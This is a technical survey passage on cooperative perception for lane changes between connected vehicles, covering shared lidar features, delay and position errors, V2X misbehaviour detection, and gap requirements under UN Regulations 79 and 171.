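1. Each vehicle's lidar produces a cloud of 3D points. A network called PointPillars sorts them into vertical columns 0.4 metres square and turns the points in each column into a set of numbers. Further layers add information from neighbouring columns, and the result is a grid of features laid out like a map.
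2. Each vehicle broadcasts its grid with its position, its heading and the uncertainty of both.
3. The ego vehicle calculates the sender's position and heading relative to its own. A small network uses them to adjust the numbers in the grid.
4. The ego vehicle moves the adjusted grid into place. To allow for positioning errors, it tries nine slightly different placements and takes a weighted average.
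5. A fusion network combines this grid with the ego vehicle's own. It has learned during training how much weight to give each vehicle at each location.
6. A final set of layers checks every cell of the combined grid for an object, and outputs a box with a position, size, orientation and confidence score.

Step 3 is necessary because moving a grid does not change the numbers inside it. Suppose the sender is on a side road, at right angles to the ego vehicle, and detects a car facing the same way as itself. The sender's features encode that car's heading as straight ahead. If the ego vehicle only rotates the grid, its detector will still output "straight ahead", now relative to the ego vehicle, and the car's orientation will be wrong by 90 degrees.

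The same problem shifts the car's estimated position. Suppose the features in a cell at position p place the car's centre at an offset Δ from the cell. After a rotation R and a shift t, the centre should be at Rp + t + RΔ. The unadjusted features put it at Rp + t + Δ, an error of (R − I)Δ, where I stands for no rotation. In simulated traffic, adjusting the features for rotation reduced the average orientation error from 46 to 11 degrees and the position error from 0.52 to 0.17 metres.

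Cars going the same way on a straight motorway have almost the same heading, so R is close to I and the error nearly disappears. The adjustment should therefore help less with an ordinary lane change than on a ramp or sharp bend, or with data from a roadside sensor that faces another way.

A sender could instead rotate its raw lidar points before calculating the features. *RSSA* found this more accurate than unadjusted sharing when positions were exact, but the method requires an extra exchange of messages and separate processing for each receiver.

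### Results on real vehicles

Benchmarks score each detected box by dividing the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two cover. A detection usually counts as correct if this overlap is at least 0.5 or 0.7. For a car 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, a box of the right size can be 0.6 metres off sideways or 1.5 metres off lengthwise and still reach 0.5. At 0.7, the limits are about 0.3 and 0.8 metres.

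Most early work used simulated data, where scores are now close to the maximum. In *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026) found that a car scored 88.4 alone and 94.8 with help from others on the simulated V2X-Sim dataset. Real recordings are harder than simulated ones. Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *CooperScene*, collected data from three connected cars and a roadside unit, and Zhao and colleagues report results for two other real-world datasets. The table gives average precision at an overlap of 0.5.

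| Dataset | Sources combined | Objects scored | One car alone | With sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR-V2X | One car, one roadside unit | Cars | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| V2X-Real | Up to two cars, two roadside units | Average of vehicles, pedestrians and trucks | 21.2 | 35.8 |
| CooperScene | Two cars | Cars | 56 | 65 |
| CooperScene | Three cars | Cars | 56 | 84 |

The rows are not comparable because the scenes and object types differ. The V2X-Real scores date from 2024. Zhao and colleagues retrained the same kind of model for longer, with more detailed lidar data, and it reached 40.3 in one run and 39.0 in another. They did not retrain the single-car baseline.

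The CooperScene comparison does not specify a radio limit. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues applied the speeds they had measured between real cellular V2X radios. At those speeds, with two other cars sharing data, the best model scored 61, compared with 72 on an unlimited link. An older model that shares 20 megabytes per frame fell from 74 to 23, mainly because its data arrived too late. A single car with a basic detector also scored about 23. Even the best model needed about 0.6 seconds to send one frame's data.

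Small changes in scoring can also hide or inflate the benefit of sharing. Zhao and colleagues at first merged all the object types in V2X-Real into one and ignored distant objects. Sharing then added only 1.6 points, compared with 14.6 under the official rules, although the two figures also come from different models. *RSSA* shows a similar effect on the same dataset. Its highest-scoring version reached 81.5 when predicted boxes had to overlap the true ones by at least 0.5 as seen from above, but 40.9 when the boxes also had to match in height and the threshold rose to 0.7. The view from above is the relevant one for a lane change.

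These datasets contain few ordinary lane changes. DAIR-V2X covers intersections, as do 16 of CooperScene's 24 scenes. Four of the others are at highway ramps and four are in car parks. Wu and colleagues also timed their cars to reach each location together, so partner cars were nearby more often than in normal traffic. The gains are good evidence that other viewpoints reveal more vehicles, but weaker evidence that they would reveal a fast car coming up in the next lane.

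Average precision also treats errors in either direction alike. A box placed a metre too far from the ego vehicle gets the same score as one placed a metre too close, although only the first makes a gap look larger than it is. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that models combining vehicle and roadside data did better overall than vehicle-only models, but could introduce position errors that matter for safety. Testing whether sharing prevents collisions requires a car that acts on what it detects.

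### Empty space and unobserved space

Before changing lanes, the ego vehicle needs evidence that the space beside and behind it is empty, not just hidden. A list of detected boxes doesn't provide this, but an occupancy grid can. It divides the road into cells and gives each one a probability of being occupied. In *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026), which combines views from several connected vehicles, every cell starts at 0.5, meaning unknown. Each vehicle with a view of the cell then updates the probability using Bayes' rule. For a report r, where P(r | occupied) is the chance of getting that report if the cell is occupied:

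- P(occupied | r) = P(r | occupied) P(occupied) / [P(r | occupied) P(occupied) + P(r | empty) P(empty)]

Suppose a sensor reports "empty" for 95 percent of empty cells and 10 percent of occupied ones. One "empty" report lowers the probability that a cell is occupied from 50 to 9.5 percent, and a second, independent one lowers it to 1.1 percent. A vehicle that cannot observe the cell leaves the probability unchanged. Double counting is a danger here too, because a single mistaken "empty" report counted twice would also lower the probability to 1.1 percent.

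*Categorized Grid and Unknown Space Causes for LiDAR-based Dynamic Occupancy Grids* (2024) separates unknown cells by cause: those outside the sensor's field of view, those inside it that returned no data, and those hidden behind an obstacle. The cause affects how the ego vehicle can fill in the missing information. If a truck hides a stretch of lane, another car's view may cover it, or the ego vehicle may be able to see it by waiting for the truck to move.

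More viewpoints leave fewer unknown cells. In simulations from *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026), one vehicle covered about a quarter of the area of interest, and six connected participants together covered most of it. The combined grid also marked slightly more empty cells as occupied, which is safer for a lane change than marking occupied cells as empty.

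An observation of empty space also goes out of date quickly. At a closing speed of 20 mph, a car gains 9 metres on the ego vehicle in one second, enough to fill a space that was empty when the sensor checked it. *Beyond Line of Sight* therefore resets every cell to 0.5 at each time step, so a cell counts as empty only if a vehicle has just observed it.

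## How shared views go wrong

Shared data can be late, misplaced, missing or false. For a lane change, the direction of a position error matters as much as its size. A sideways error of more than 1.8 metres, half the width of a lane, makes a car appear to be in the wrong lane. A much larger error along the road leaves the car in the correct lane but changes the apparent size of the gap.

The table gives examples for a car directly behind the ego vehicle on a straight road.

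| Error | Shift along the lane | Shift sideways | Apparent lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms of uncorrected delay, car at 30 m/s | 3 m | None | Correct |
| 900 ms of uncorrected delay, car at 30 m/s | 27 m | None | Correct |
| 1° heading error, car 60 m away | About 1 cm | 1 m | Correct |
| 2° heading error, car 60 m away | About 4 cm | 2.1 m | Wrong |
| 2 m satellite error along the road | 2 m | None | Correct |
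| 2 m satellite error across the road | None | 2 m | Wrong |

### Late data

Delay builds up while the sender processes its sensor data, waits for the radio channel and transmits. A receiver that does not correct for the delay places a moving car where it used to be. A car catching up from behind then appears further back than it is, so the gap looks larger. This is more dangerous than the error for a car ahead, which appears closer than it is.

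Neural-network features take much longer to send than object lists. Yang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Fresh, Not Full*, studied delays from the CooperScene recordings, where features from two cars and a roadside unit took 893 milliseconds to arrive over real cellular V2X radios. A car approaching at 65 mph covers 26 metres in that time, so a car 44 metres back would appear to be 70 metres back.

This delay reduced average precision from 70 to 54 when Yang and colleagues replayed the recordings. In one scene, a car had moved 5.6 metres in 0.8 seconds, and the combined view missed it at its new position and falsely detected a car at the old one. The first 100 milliseconds of delay caused more than half of the total loss in a test that used separate recordings and a stricter measure.

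Correcting an object list for delay can introduce a sideways error on a bend. If the receiver extrapolates a car straight ahead for 0.9 seconds at 30 m/s, and the bend has a radius of 500 metres, the estimated position is 0.7 metres too far toward the outside. If the car also starts drifting sideways at 0.7 m/s just after the measurement, that can add another 0.6 metres of error. Together, these errors could take up about three-quarters of the 1.8-metre margin.

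Features are harder to correct, so Yang and colleagues designed Mirror-JEPA, which sends fewer of them. The sender keeps an exact copy of the feature grid that the receiver holds. For each cell, the sender instructs the receiver to keep the old features, clear them, replace them with a prediction that both vehicles can calculate, or use new features from the message. The sender allows a prediction only after comparing it with its own current data.

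Mirror-JEPA sends a full grid every tenth frame and, in between, small updates that arrive within 100 milliseconds. It raised average precision to 69, almost as high as with no delay. It also produced about 90 percent fewer false detections in places vehicles had just left than sending the full grid every frame did.

Which cells were sent made a large difference. In a related test, sending the cells that had changed most recovered about 80 percent of the lost accuracy with 6 percent of the data. Sending the cells where the detector was most confident recovered less than 5 percent, no better than choosing cells at random. A detector may be very confident about a parked car, but the old data already shows that car in the right place.

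Yang and colleagues modelled the radio link with fixed delays. The sender also has to know which messages arrived, and when, or its copy of the receiver's grid will no longer be accurate. Unexpected packet loss could therefore undermine the method.

### Misplaced data

An error in the sender's heading rotates the reported position of every object around the sender. For an object at distance d and a heading error δ, the sideways shift is d sin δ. A 1.7-degree error shifts an object 60 metres away by 1.8 metres, and a 1-degree error causes the same shift at 103 metres.

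Smaller errors can also add up. A 1-degree heading error shifts the reported position of an object 60 metres away by about 1 metre, and a 0.8-metre satellite positioning error in the same direction is enough to put the object in the wrong lane.

*Fusion or Confusion?* simulates satellite errors with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 metres. If sideways errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the chance that a car in the middle of its lane appears in the wrong one is:

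| Standard deviation | Error in one car's position | Independent errors in both cars' positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.03% | 1% |
| 2 m | 37% | 52% |

Nearby cars share some satellite positioning errors, which partly cancel when their positions are compared, so the last column is probably too pessimistic. Even so, 2-metre errors are too large to assign a car to a lane without other evidence.

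A sideways error in an approaching car's reported position can make an occupied lane look free. If the car is in the lane the driver wants to enter, an error one way places it directly behind the driver's own car, and an error the other way places it two lanes over. The same kind of error can make a car two lanes over appear to be in the target lane and cause a false intervention.

Position errors also create ghost vehicles. In the simulation by Mohammadisarab and colleagues, noisier sensors, with a typical error of about 5 percent of the distance, raised the average number of ghosts per 50-metre band from one to four. The share of vehicles that the system located to within 5 metres fell from 98 to about 75 percent. Since 5 metres is more than a lane's width, the system may have placed even some of these vehicles in the wrong lane.

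Ghosts appeared even when sensors were accurate and satellite positioning errors were small. *Fusion or Confusion?* traces some of them to a matching rule that never merges two objects from the same sender. Suppose a van reports two cars close together, and the ego vehicle matches its own detection of the first car to the van's report of the second. The van's report of the first car may then have nothing to match and become a ghost.

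Position errors grew as the share of equipped vehicles rose and more data became available, even for vehicles that the receiver had matched correctly. Within 50 metres, these errors stayed below 1 metre with accurate sensors and good satellite positioning, but the worst 5 percent exceeded 4 metres with noisy sensors.

Vehicles can correct some position errors by comparing objects they have both detected, or by using path history to work out the lane. The receiver can also use the stated uncertainty by treating both lanes as possibly occupied if the 95 percent range crosses a lane line. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, that range is about 1 metre either way and fits inside the lane. With a standard deviation of 2 metres, it is about 4 metres either way, so nearly every nearby car would block the lane change.

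### Missing data

Radio messages can fail to arrive because the sender is too far away, something blocks the signal or two transmissions overlap. In the simulation by Mohammadisarab and colleagues, only 35 percent of messages arrived from 500 metres away. But with half of all vehicles connected, an average of 3.4 of them detected the same object, so the ego vehicle usually received at least one report. Lost messages caused the proportion of vehicles located to fall by about 8 percent at 500 metres and had almost no effect at short and medium distances.

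Repeating messages frequently also makes up for lost ones. If 80 percent are lost at random, one in five arrives, so the average wait is half a second at ten messages a second and five seconds at one message a second. A car at 120 km/h covers 17 metres in half a second and 167 metres in five seconds. This helps explain why the roadside server that Wang and colleagues tested still worked with 80 percent losses at the faster rate but not at the slower one.

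In practice, message losses are not always random. A truck between two cars may block every message for several seconds, and sending them more often would not help.

A sender may also leave out an object to save capacity. *Resilience of Task-Oriented V2X Networks to Incomplete Information Sharing* (2026) examines a rule in which a sender assumes that its intended receivers already know about any object it has learned about by radio. Under this rule, a truck that receives the van's report of the motorcycle would leave the motorcycle out of its own message. If the ego vehicle can receive the truck's messages but not the van's, it would never learn about the motorcycle.

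Receivers also need a time limit for keeping an object after reports of it stop. In the system from Wang and colleagues, each vehicle checks its list every half second and deletes entries more than a second old, so an entry can last up to 1.5 seconds. A car closing at 20 mph gets 13 metres closer in that time. Once its entry is deleted, the receiver should treat the space as unobserved, because the car may still be there.

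### When cooperation made driving worse

In their September 2025 study, Guo and colleagues compared what a car detected on its own with what it detected after combining data from others. They sorted the errors into six patterns:

| | Missed object | Misplaced object | False object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car was correct on its own | Cooperation loses the object | Cooperation moves it | Cooperation adds one |
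| The car was wrong on its own | It stays missed | It stays misplaced | It stays in the view |

In most set-ups, sharing views more often failed to fix an existing error than created a new one. Late fusion was more prone than the other methods to adding false objects. When every vehicle had lidar, it added an average of 1.1 per frame, compared with 0.3 or fewer for the others.

Replacing lidar with cameras lowered the average precision of late fusion from 96 to 73, while a mixture of the two gave 87. The four intermediate fusion models fell further, to between 49 and 60 with cameras. Sharing views with either another car or a roadside unit was better than having no partner. Another car helped more than a roadside unit in late and intermediate fusion, but less in early fusion.

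Guo and colleagues then tested four of the systems in CARLA, a driving simulator. They started with 32 town routes and kept only those the driving software completed without a violation when it had perfect information. Roadside units supplied the shared data. In separate runs, the researchers delayed the data by 500 to 1,000 milliseconds or added position errors of up to 0.6 metres along each axis and heading errors of up to 0.6 degrees.

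The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and other violations.

| System | Normal communication | Delay | Position and heading errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 77.1 | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| Late fusion | 78.9 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| F-Cooper (intermediate) | 75.9 | 71.2 | 62.5 |
| V2X-ViT (intermediate) | 81.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |
| One car alone | 69.1 | – | – |

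Every cooperative system beat the single car under normal conditions. Under disturbed conditions, three of the eight results were worse than the single car's: early fusion and F-Cooper with position and heading errors, and V2X-ViT with delay. Late fusion still had a higher driving score than the single car with either type of disturbance, but with delay it collided on as many routes.

The differences in collisions are small. The single car collided on 36.8 percent of routes, and each of the three worst set-ups on 42.1 percent. All the published collision rates are consistent with a total of 19 routes, which would mean seven collisions for the single car and eight for each of the other three. The results show that bad shared data can cancel the benefit of cooperation, but there are too few of them to tell how often it would.

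The position and heading errors in this test were too small to put a car in the wrong lane, but errors of that size can still be dangerous when someone is crossing the road. Even at 60 metres, they add up to a sideways shift of at most 1.2 metres. In one run, the system misplaced a hidden pedestrian, and the car hit them because it didn't slow down in time.

### False data and digital signatures

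A vehicle can send false data because a sensor is faulty or because someone has tampered with its software. It may report another vehicle that does not exist or leave out one that does. The *White Paper on Misbehaviour Detection* (2022), from the connected-vehicle industry association 5GAA, uses "misbehaviour" for both deliberate and accidental cases.

Digital signatures protect against outsiders. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes a US design in which the sender signs every status message and the receiver checks the signature before acting on the message. The sender also attaches a certificate showing that the device belongs to the trusted system without revealing the driver's identity. Several companies now issue these certificates in the US, according to USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security*.

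A valid signature proves that a message came from a certificate holder and that nobody changed it on the way, but a compromised vehicle can still sign false data. Checking signatures therefore catches what *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) calls "bogus" messages, which have a flawed signature, but not "spurious" ones, which have a proper signature and flawed contents.

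Vehicles can report suspicious senders to a central authority, which can withdraw their certificates. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) defines a format for these reports in the US. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) defines another, and its current version dates from January 2026. But an investigation takes longer than a lane change, so the receiving vehicle also needs its own checks.

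Some of these checks need only one message. The receiver can reject a report of an impossible speed, or of an object outside the area that the sender's sensors cover. A more carefully chosen false report would pass these checks, so the receiver also has to compare messages from different vehicles.

### Cross-checking between vehicles

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence against fabricated data in which each vehicle shares a map that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown. The receiver looks for places that one vehicle marks as free and another as occupied, then checks the detected objects against the merged map. The system detected 91.5 percent of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 3 percent, provided at least one uncompromised vehicle could observe the affected area.

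Other defences build a trust score for each sender over time. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) gives less weight to senders with low scores. However, MATE combines evidence about all the objects a vehicle reports, which means many correct reports can outweigh a false one.

SABER, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, introduced in October 2026, keeps a separate record for each sender and object. It adds up the evidence of persistent contradictions in a running total S:

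- Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)
- after a contradiction, ℓ = ln(p₁/p₀)
- after a report without one, ℓ = ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

Here p₀ is how often reports from uncompromised vehicles are contradicted, and p₁ is the higher rate the system is designed to detect. If p₀ is 5 percent and p₁ is 50 percent, each contradiction adds 2.3 and each consistent report subtracts 0.64. With a threshold of 9, four contradictions in a row would trigger a closer examination.

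SABER then compares the sender's reports with those of the other vehicles only. The lowest score for any object it examines limits the sender's overall trust score, so correct reports about other objects cannot hide a false one.

The researchers tested SABER and MATE on simulated scenes with three to five connected vehicles, one of them compromised. The table gives results for object lists with one false or missing object. A false alarm means the system flagged an uncompromised vehicle.

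| Attack | Length | SABER detected | SABER false alarms | MATE detected | MATE false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented object | 5 frames | 1.2% | 0.6% | 19.5% | 16.6% |
| Invented object | 10 frames | 100% | 5.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| Invented object | 20 frames | 98.4% | 7.5% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Real object left out | 5 frames | 75.3% | 3.1% | 99.5% | 16.5% |
| Real object left out | 10 frames | 90.3% | 3.5% | 97.2% | 14.5% |
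| Real object left out | 20 frames | 93.2% | 6.8% | 88.7% | 13.8% |

SABER was much better than MATE at catching invented objects that lasted ten frames or more, and it raised fewer false alarms throughout. But at ten frames a second, SABER would almost always miss an invented car that lasts half a second, which may be long enough to trigger a warning. MATE caught more of the shorter omissions but flagged about one in seven uncompromised vehicles.

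These tests also required at least two uncompromised vehicles to be able to see the place where the invented object appeared. With only one, the receiver has two conflicting reports and may be unable to tell which is wrong. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (2021) says the receiver should then become more suspicious of both vehicles, because one may have invented the object or the other may have left it out. If no other vehicle can see the place, the receiver cannot check the report at all.

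Shared data is hard to verify during a lane change around an obstruction. The ego vehicle needs the data because its own sensors cannot observe the space, so it cannot confirm the data itself. On a quiet road, only one other connected vehicle may be in the right place, leaving no second source to check against.

SABER treats an object's absence from a message as evidence that the object is not there only if the sender has declared that it can observe that spot. A compromised vehicle could falsely declare that its view is blocked, and SABER does not try to detect this. The receiver then loses a source of information, but it does not get a false report that the space is empty.

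### An invented car and a missing car

If a shared view reports a nonexistent car in the next lane, the ego vehicle reacts needlessly. It may warn the driver or, if its design allows, steer or brake. A warning may only delay the lane change, since the driver can look again and the ego vehicle's own sensors may be able to check the space. Sudden braking with a truck close behind is more dangerous.

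When the shared view omits an approaching car, the warning lamp stays off, just as it does when the lane is empty. This falsely reassures the driver, and nothing prompts them to look again. If the car is also out of sight, the driver and the ego vehicle's sensors may both fail to detect it before the lane change begins.

A receiver that discards every doubtful report will discard some false reports of cars, but also some reports of real ones. When it rejects a report of a car, it should therefore mark the space as unobserved, not empty. It should also require stronger evidence that a lane is clear than that a car might be there.

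## Deciding whether a lane change is safe

Once the ego vehicle knows how far back an approaching car is and how fast it is travelling, it can calculate whether the gap is large enough. The approaching driver needs time to notice the lane change, and then room to slow down without braking hard. A simple estimate of the distance needed is:

- distance needed = Δv·t + Δv²/(2b)

Here Δv is the closing speed, t is the approaching driver's reaction time, and b is the hardest braking that the lane change may reasonably force on that driver. The gap shrinks by Δv·t before the driver reacts. The driver then brakes for Δv/b seconds until the speeds match, and the average closing speed over that period is Δv/2, which gives the second term.

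A common value for b is 3 metres per second squared. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass and colleagues, 2025) describes harder braking as uncommon on highways. With that value and a reaction time of 1 second, closing speeds of 10, 20 and 30 m/s need gaps of about 27, 87 and 180 metres. A sensor range of 60 metres is enough only for closing speeds up to about 16 m/s (58 km/h).

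The formula assumes that the ego vehicle holds its speed, that the road is straight and dry, and that the approaching driver is paying attention. If the ego driver accelerates, the distance needed falls. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, it grows by 20 metres if the approaching driver takes 2 seconds to react instead of 1. The formula also leaves no gap between the cars once they reach the same speed.

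Errors in speed matter more as the closing speed rises. If the true closing speed is 1 m/s higher than the estimate, the distance needed grows by about 4.5 metres at 10 m/s and 8 metres at 20 m/s. A cautious system would therefore compare the shortest gap its data allow with the longest distance the approaching car might need.

Timing also matters, because the gap keeps shrinking after the driver signals. In NHTSA's 65 mph test, the approaching car is 44 metres back when the signal comes on, and about a second later the slower car starts moving sideways at 0.7 m/s. If the slower car is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane, its wheels reach the line after another 1.3 seconds. The gap is then about 23 metres, so the lane change narrowly passes the formula's 22-metre minimum.

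### The gap that regulations require

Regulators have added a margin to this formula for systems that steer the car into the next lane themselves. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) applies to systems that do this after the driver signals. With v as the ego vehicle's speed, it requires:

- distance needed = Δv·t + Δv²/(2b) + v × 1 second

The last term keeps the cars at least one second apart. The regulation sets b at 3 m/s² and t at 0.4 seconds, counted from the moment the ego vehicle's front wheel touches the lane line. Such a short reaction time is plausible only because the turn signal must have been on for at least 3 seconds by then, giving the other driver some notice.

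A newer United Nations regulation, No. 171, covers systems that assist with both steering and speed while the driver stays responsible. It allows t to be 0.4 seconds only if the ego vehicle has detected the full width of the approaching vehicle for at least a second while moving toward the line. Otherwise, t is 1.4 seconds.

The table shows the distances for a car approaching at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

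| Ego vehicle's speed | Closing speed | Simple formula, t = 1 s | UN formula, t = 0.4 s | UN formula, t = 1.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 10 m/s | 27 m | 41 m | 51 m |
| 10 m/s | 20 m/s | 87 m | 85 m | 105 m |
| Almost stationary | 30 m/s | 180 m | 162 m | 192 m |

The extra second of separation adds the most distance when both cars are travelling fast. In the NHTSA example, the UN formula requires at least 37 metres when the wheels reach the line, so an automatic system would have to refuse a lane change that the simple formula allows.

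Human drivers often change lanes with less room than UN Regulation 171 requires. In autumn 2024, Mattas and colleagues drove six instrumented cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville and recorded 692 lane changes. In 161 of them, another test car was within 100 metres in the target lane. The researchers examined the gaps for three car models and found that both the drivers and the automatic systems often began lane changes with less room than the regulation requires, though it does not apply in the US.

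Most of these short gaps did not lead to hard braking. Mattas and colleagues found only one automatic lane change that made the following driver brake harder than 3 m/s², and people in the cars involved considered it unsafe. After the other lane changes, the following drivers often tolerated a short gap and let it grow gradually. These drivers were taking part in the experiment, though, and were probably more alert than ordinary drivers.

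The UN distance is therefore a cautious condition for letting a machine start a lane change. If it were used to judge whether a human driver is about to crash, it would often raise false alarms during ordinary driving. One proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, would let manufacturers use their own formula under Regulation 79 because the existing formula requires gaps that seldom occur in some traffic.

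The values above come from an earlier text of the rules, which are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists a May 2026 proposal to amend the limit on the approaching vehicle's braking at speeds up to 60 km/h. Regulators adopted a new series of amendments to Regulation 171 the following month, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

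### Mistaking an unsafe lane change for a safe one

A gap formula is useful only for cars that the ego vehicle knows about. In 2020, Sergei Avedisov and colleagues at Toyota and the University of Michigan proposed a measure called "perceived safety" for the effect of cars the vehicle doesn't know about. It compares what is safe, given the true positions of all vehicles, with what appears safe from the ego vehicle's own sensors and the messages it receives.

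The framework checks a lane change against three conditions:

- **Rear-end:** a car behind in the target lane must have enough room to avoid hitting the ego vehicle.
- **Front-end:** the ego vehicle must have enough room to avoid hitting a car ahead in that lane.
- **Sideswipe:** no vehicle may be alongside.

If the ego vehicle has not detected a car, the framework counts that car as safe, as a blind spot warning lamp does. Avedisov and colleagues then calculated an error measure, PE:

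- PE = time when a lane change is unsafe but appears safe / total time when it is unsafe

A PE of 0 means that the ego vehicle recognises every unsafe moment, and a PE of 1 means that it recognises none.

The simulated cars' sensors had a range of 60 metres. With one lane moving at 20 m/s and the other at 30 m/s, the paper reports a PE of 0.21, meaning the ego vehicle missed about a fifth of the unsafe time. The simple formula does not reproduce this figure. At a constant closing speed of 10 m/s, it requires only 27 metres, which is well within the sensors' range, so PE would be zero. The paper's value presumably depends on its model of how the cars move and brake.

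PE rose above 0.6 when one lane was almost stationary and the traffic beside it was fast, as when a driver pulls out of a blocked lane. The simple formula gives a similar result. At a closing speed of 30 m/s, a lane change becomes unsafe when the approaching car is 180 metres back, but the sensor does not detect that car until it is 60 metres away. The car is undetected for 120 of the 180 metres, or two-thirds of the time it takes to arrive.

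Errors fell when a connected car behind the ego vehicle reported the approaching vehicle, and fell further when the connected car was further back. This is expected if the connected car's sensors also reach 60 metres to the rear. From 30 metres behind the ego vehicle, it would extend the view to 90 metres, leaving half of the approach unobserved according to the simple formula. From 100 metres behind, it would extend the view to 160 metres, leaving only a ninth unobserved.

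The benefit can't keep growing as the connected car gets farther behind the ego vehicle. Beyond 120 metres, neither the connected car's forward sensors nor the ego vehicle's rear sensors cover part of the road between them. The connected car also has to stay within radio range.

*Awareness Assessment of Connected Vehicles in Highway Driving* (Avedisov, Sakr and colleagues, 2021) later applied the framework to experimental data from traffic in which only some vehicles had radios. Collective perception messages were much better than status messages at revealing safety-critical vehicles when the share of equipped vehicles was low or moderate. When the share was high, status messages were enough, since most of the critical vehicles could transmit their own status.

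### What the simulation leaves out

The 2020 simulation assumes perfect messages, which probably makes sharing look more useful than it would be on the road. Suppose a car is closing at 30 m/s on an almost stationary ego vehicle, and its reported position is 0.9 seconds old, about the delay that Yang and colleagues studied. Without correction for the delay, a gap of 165 metres would appear to be 192 metres and pass the simple test, even though the actual gap is shorter than the 180 metres needed.

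Other work on hidden vehicles has the same weakness. In *V2V-Enhanced Collision Risk Prediction Beyond the Sensing Horizon Using Prefix-Based Temporal Modeling*, Leon Cachott, Assi and colleagues replaced the fixed formula with a neural network that uses the other vehicle's distance, direction, heading and speed to estimate the probability of a collision in every frame. If the ego vehicle's sensors cannot detect the other vehicle, the network uses the position that vehicle broadcasts.

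In simulations of intersections with a blocked view, the broadcasts recovered 1.35 seconds of warning time and allowed warnings up to about 2.3 seconds before a collision. The simulation did not include communication delays or lost messages, and it modelled one-tenth-scale cars with an average top speed of 3.75 m/s. An approach on a motorway would involve much greater distances.

Avedisov's simulation also has only two lanes. On a wider road, a car two lanes over can move into the same space as the ego vehicle at the same time. That car is not in the target lane when the ego vehicle checks, so none of the three conditions would detect the danger. The software would have to predict the other car's movement or receive its plan by radio.

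Another assumption is that cars always detect a vehicle directly alongside. NHTSA's blind spot tests showed that real systems are less reliable. Missed detections would raise PE even at low closing speeds, where a 60-metre range is ample.

PE also measures only one kind of mistake, judging a lane change safe when it is unsafe. A car that judged every lane change unsafe would have a perfect PE of 0, but its judgement would be useless to the driver. To compare two systems fairly, researchers would also need to know how much safe time each one judges unsafe.

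### If unseen space counts as unsafe

The framework could instead treat unobserved space as occupied. This would stop a short sensor range from making an unsafe lane change appear safe, but the ego vehicle would reject many safe ones. In an almost stationary lane beside traffic moving at 30 m/s, it would need to observe 180 metres of the next lane. With a 60-metre sensor, it could never approve a lane change, even on an empty road.

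Regulation 171 is less extreme. If the system detects no approaching vehicle, it must assume that there is one at the limit of the system's actual rearward detection range, travelling at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. The lane change is allowed only if this assumed vehicle would have enough room to slow down.

This rule sets a minimum speed for the ego vehicle because a slower car needs to see further back. The table uses the UN formula with the 0.4-second reaction time.

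| Distance observed to the rear | Speed limit | Lowest speed at which the system may change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 55 m | 130 km/h | 85 km/h |
| 60 m | 130 km/h | 80 km/h |
| 60 m | 100 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 120 m | 130 km/h | 42 km/h |

Regulation 79 requires a range of at least 55 metres and uses the same calculation. The last row shows that the minimum speed would fall by almost half if shared data reliably doubled the observed distance from 60 to 120 metres.

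An obstruction has the opposite effect. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a system with less than about 36 metres of the target lane in view could not meet the requirement at any legal speed. If a van hides everything beyond 30 metres, the system has to wait for the view to improve.

The rule does not protect against speeding. Suppose the ego vehicle changes lanes at 80 km/h with a 60-metre view, and a car doing 160 km/h is just out of range. The faster driver would have to brake at almost 5 m/s² merely to avoid contact.

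Regulation 79 also requires evidence that the sensors are working. Each time the engine starts, the system may not change lanes until it has detected a moving object beyond its declared minimum range. It must also detect when dirt, ice or snow has blocked a sensor. Without these checks, the system would get the same result from a blocked sensor as from an empty road.

Automated driving researchers have faced the same trade-off. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) presents a method that calculates every position a hidden vehicle could reach and plans a path that avoids them all. The method prevented every collision in three intersection scenarios while keeping traffic moving. But *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) points out that methods of this type often drive too cautiously, because they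 assume a vehicle could emerge at top speed at any moment.

A car can reduce this drawback by planning for later observations. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) develops a planner that accounts for hidden objects as a car approaches the crest of a hill. The planner makes a new plan every 0.2 seconds, and the car must remain able to stop if a stationary vehicle appears just beyond its current view. A car changing lanes could similarly move toward the line while remaining able to return to the middle of its lane. This might give a sensor near the side of the car a better view past the vehicle behind.

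How a system should treat unseen space also depends on what the system does. An automatic lane-change system can wait when it cannot see the space, and the driver can still steer manually. A warning system that treated all unseen space as dangerous would produce alerts almost constantly in slow traffic. The distinction between a detected car and unobserved space matters even more for a system that intervenes, because the driver may clearly see a lane that the sensors cannot cover.

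### Predicting the lane change

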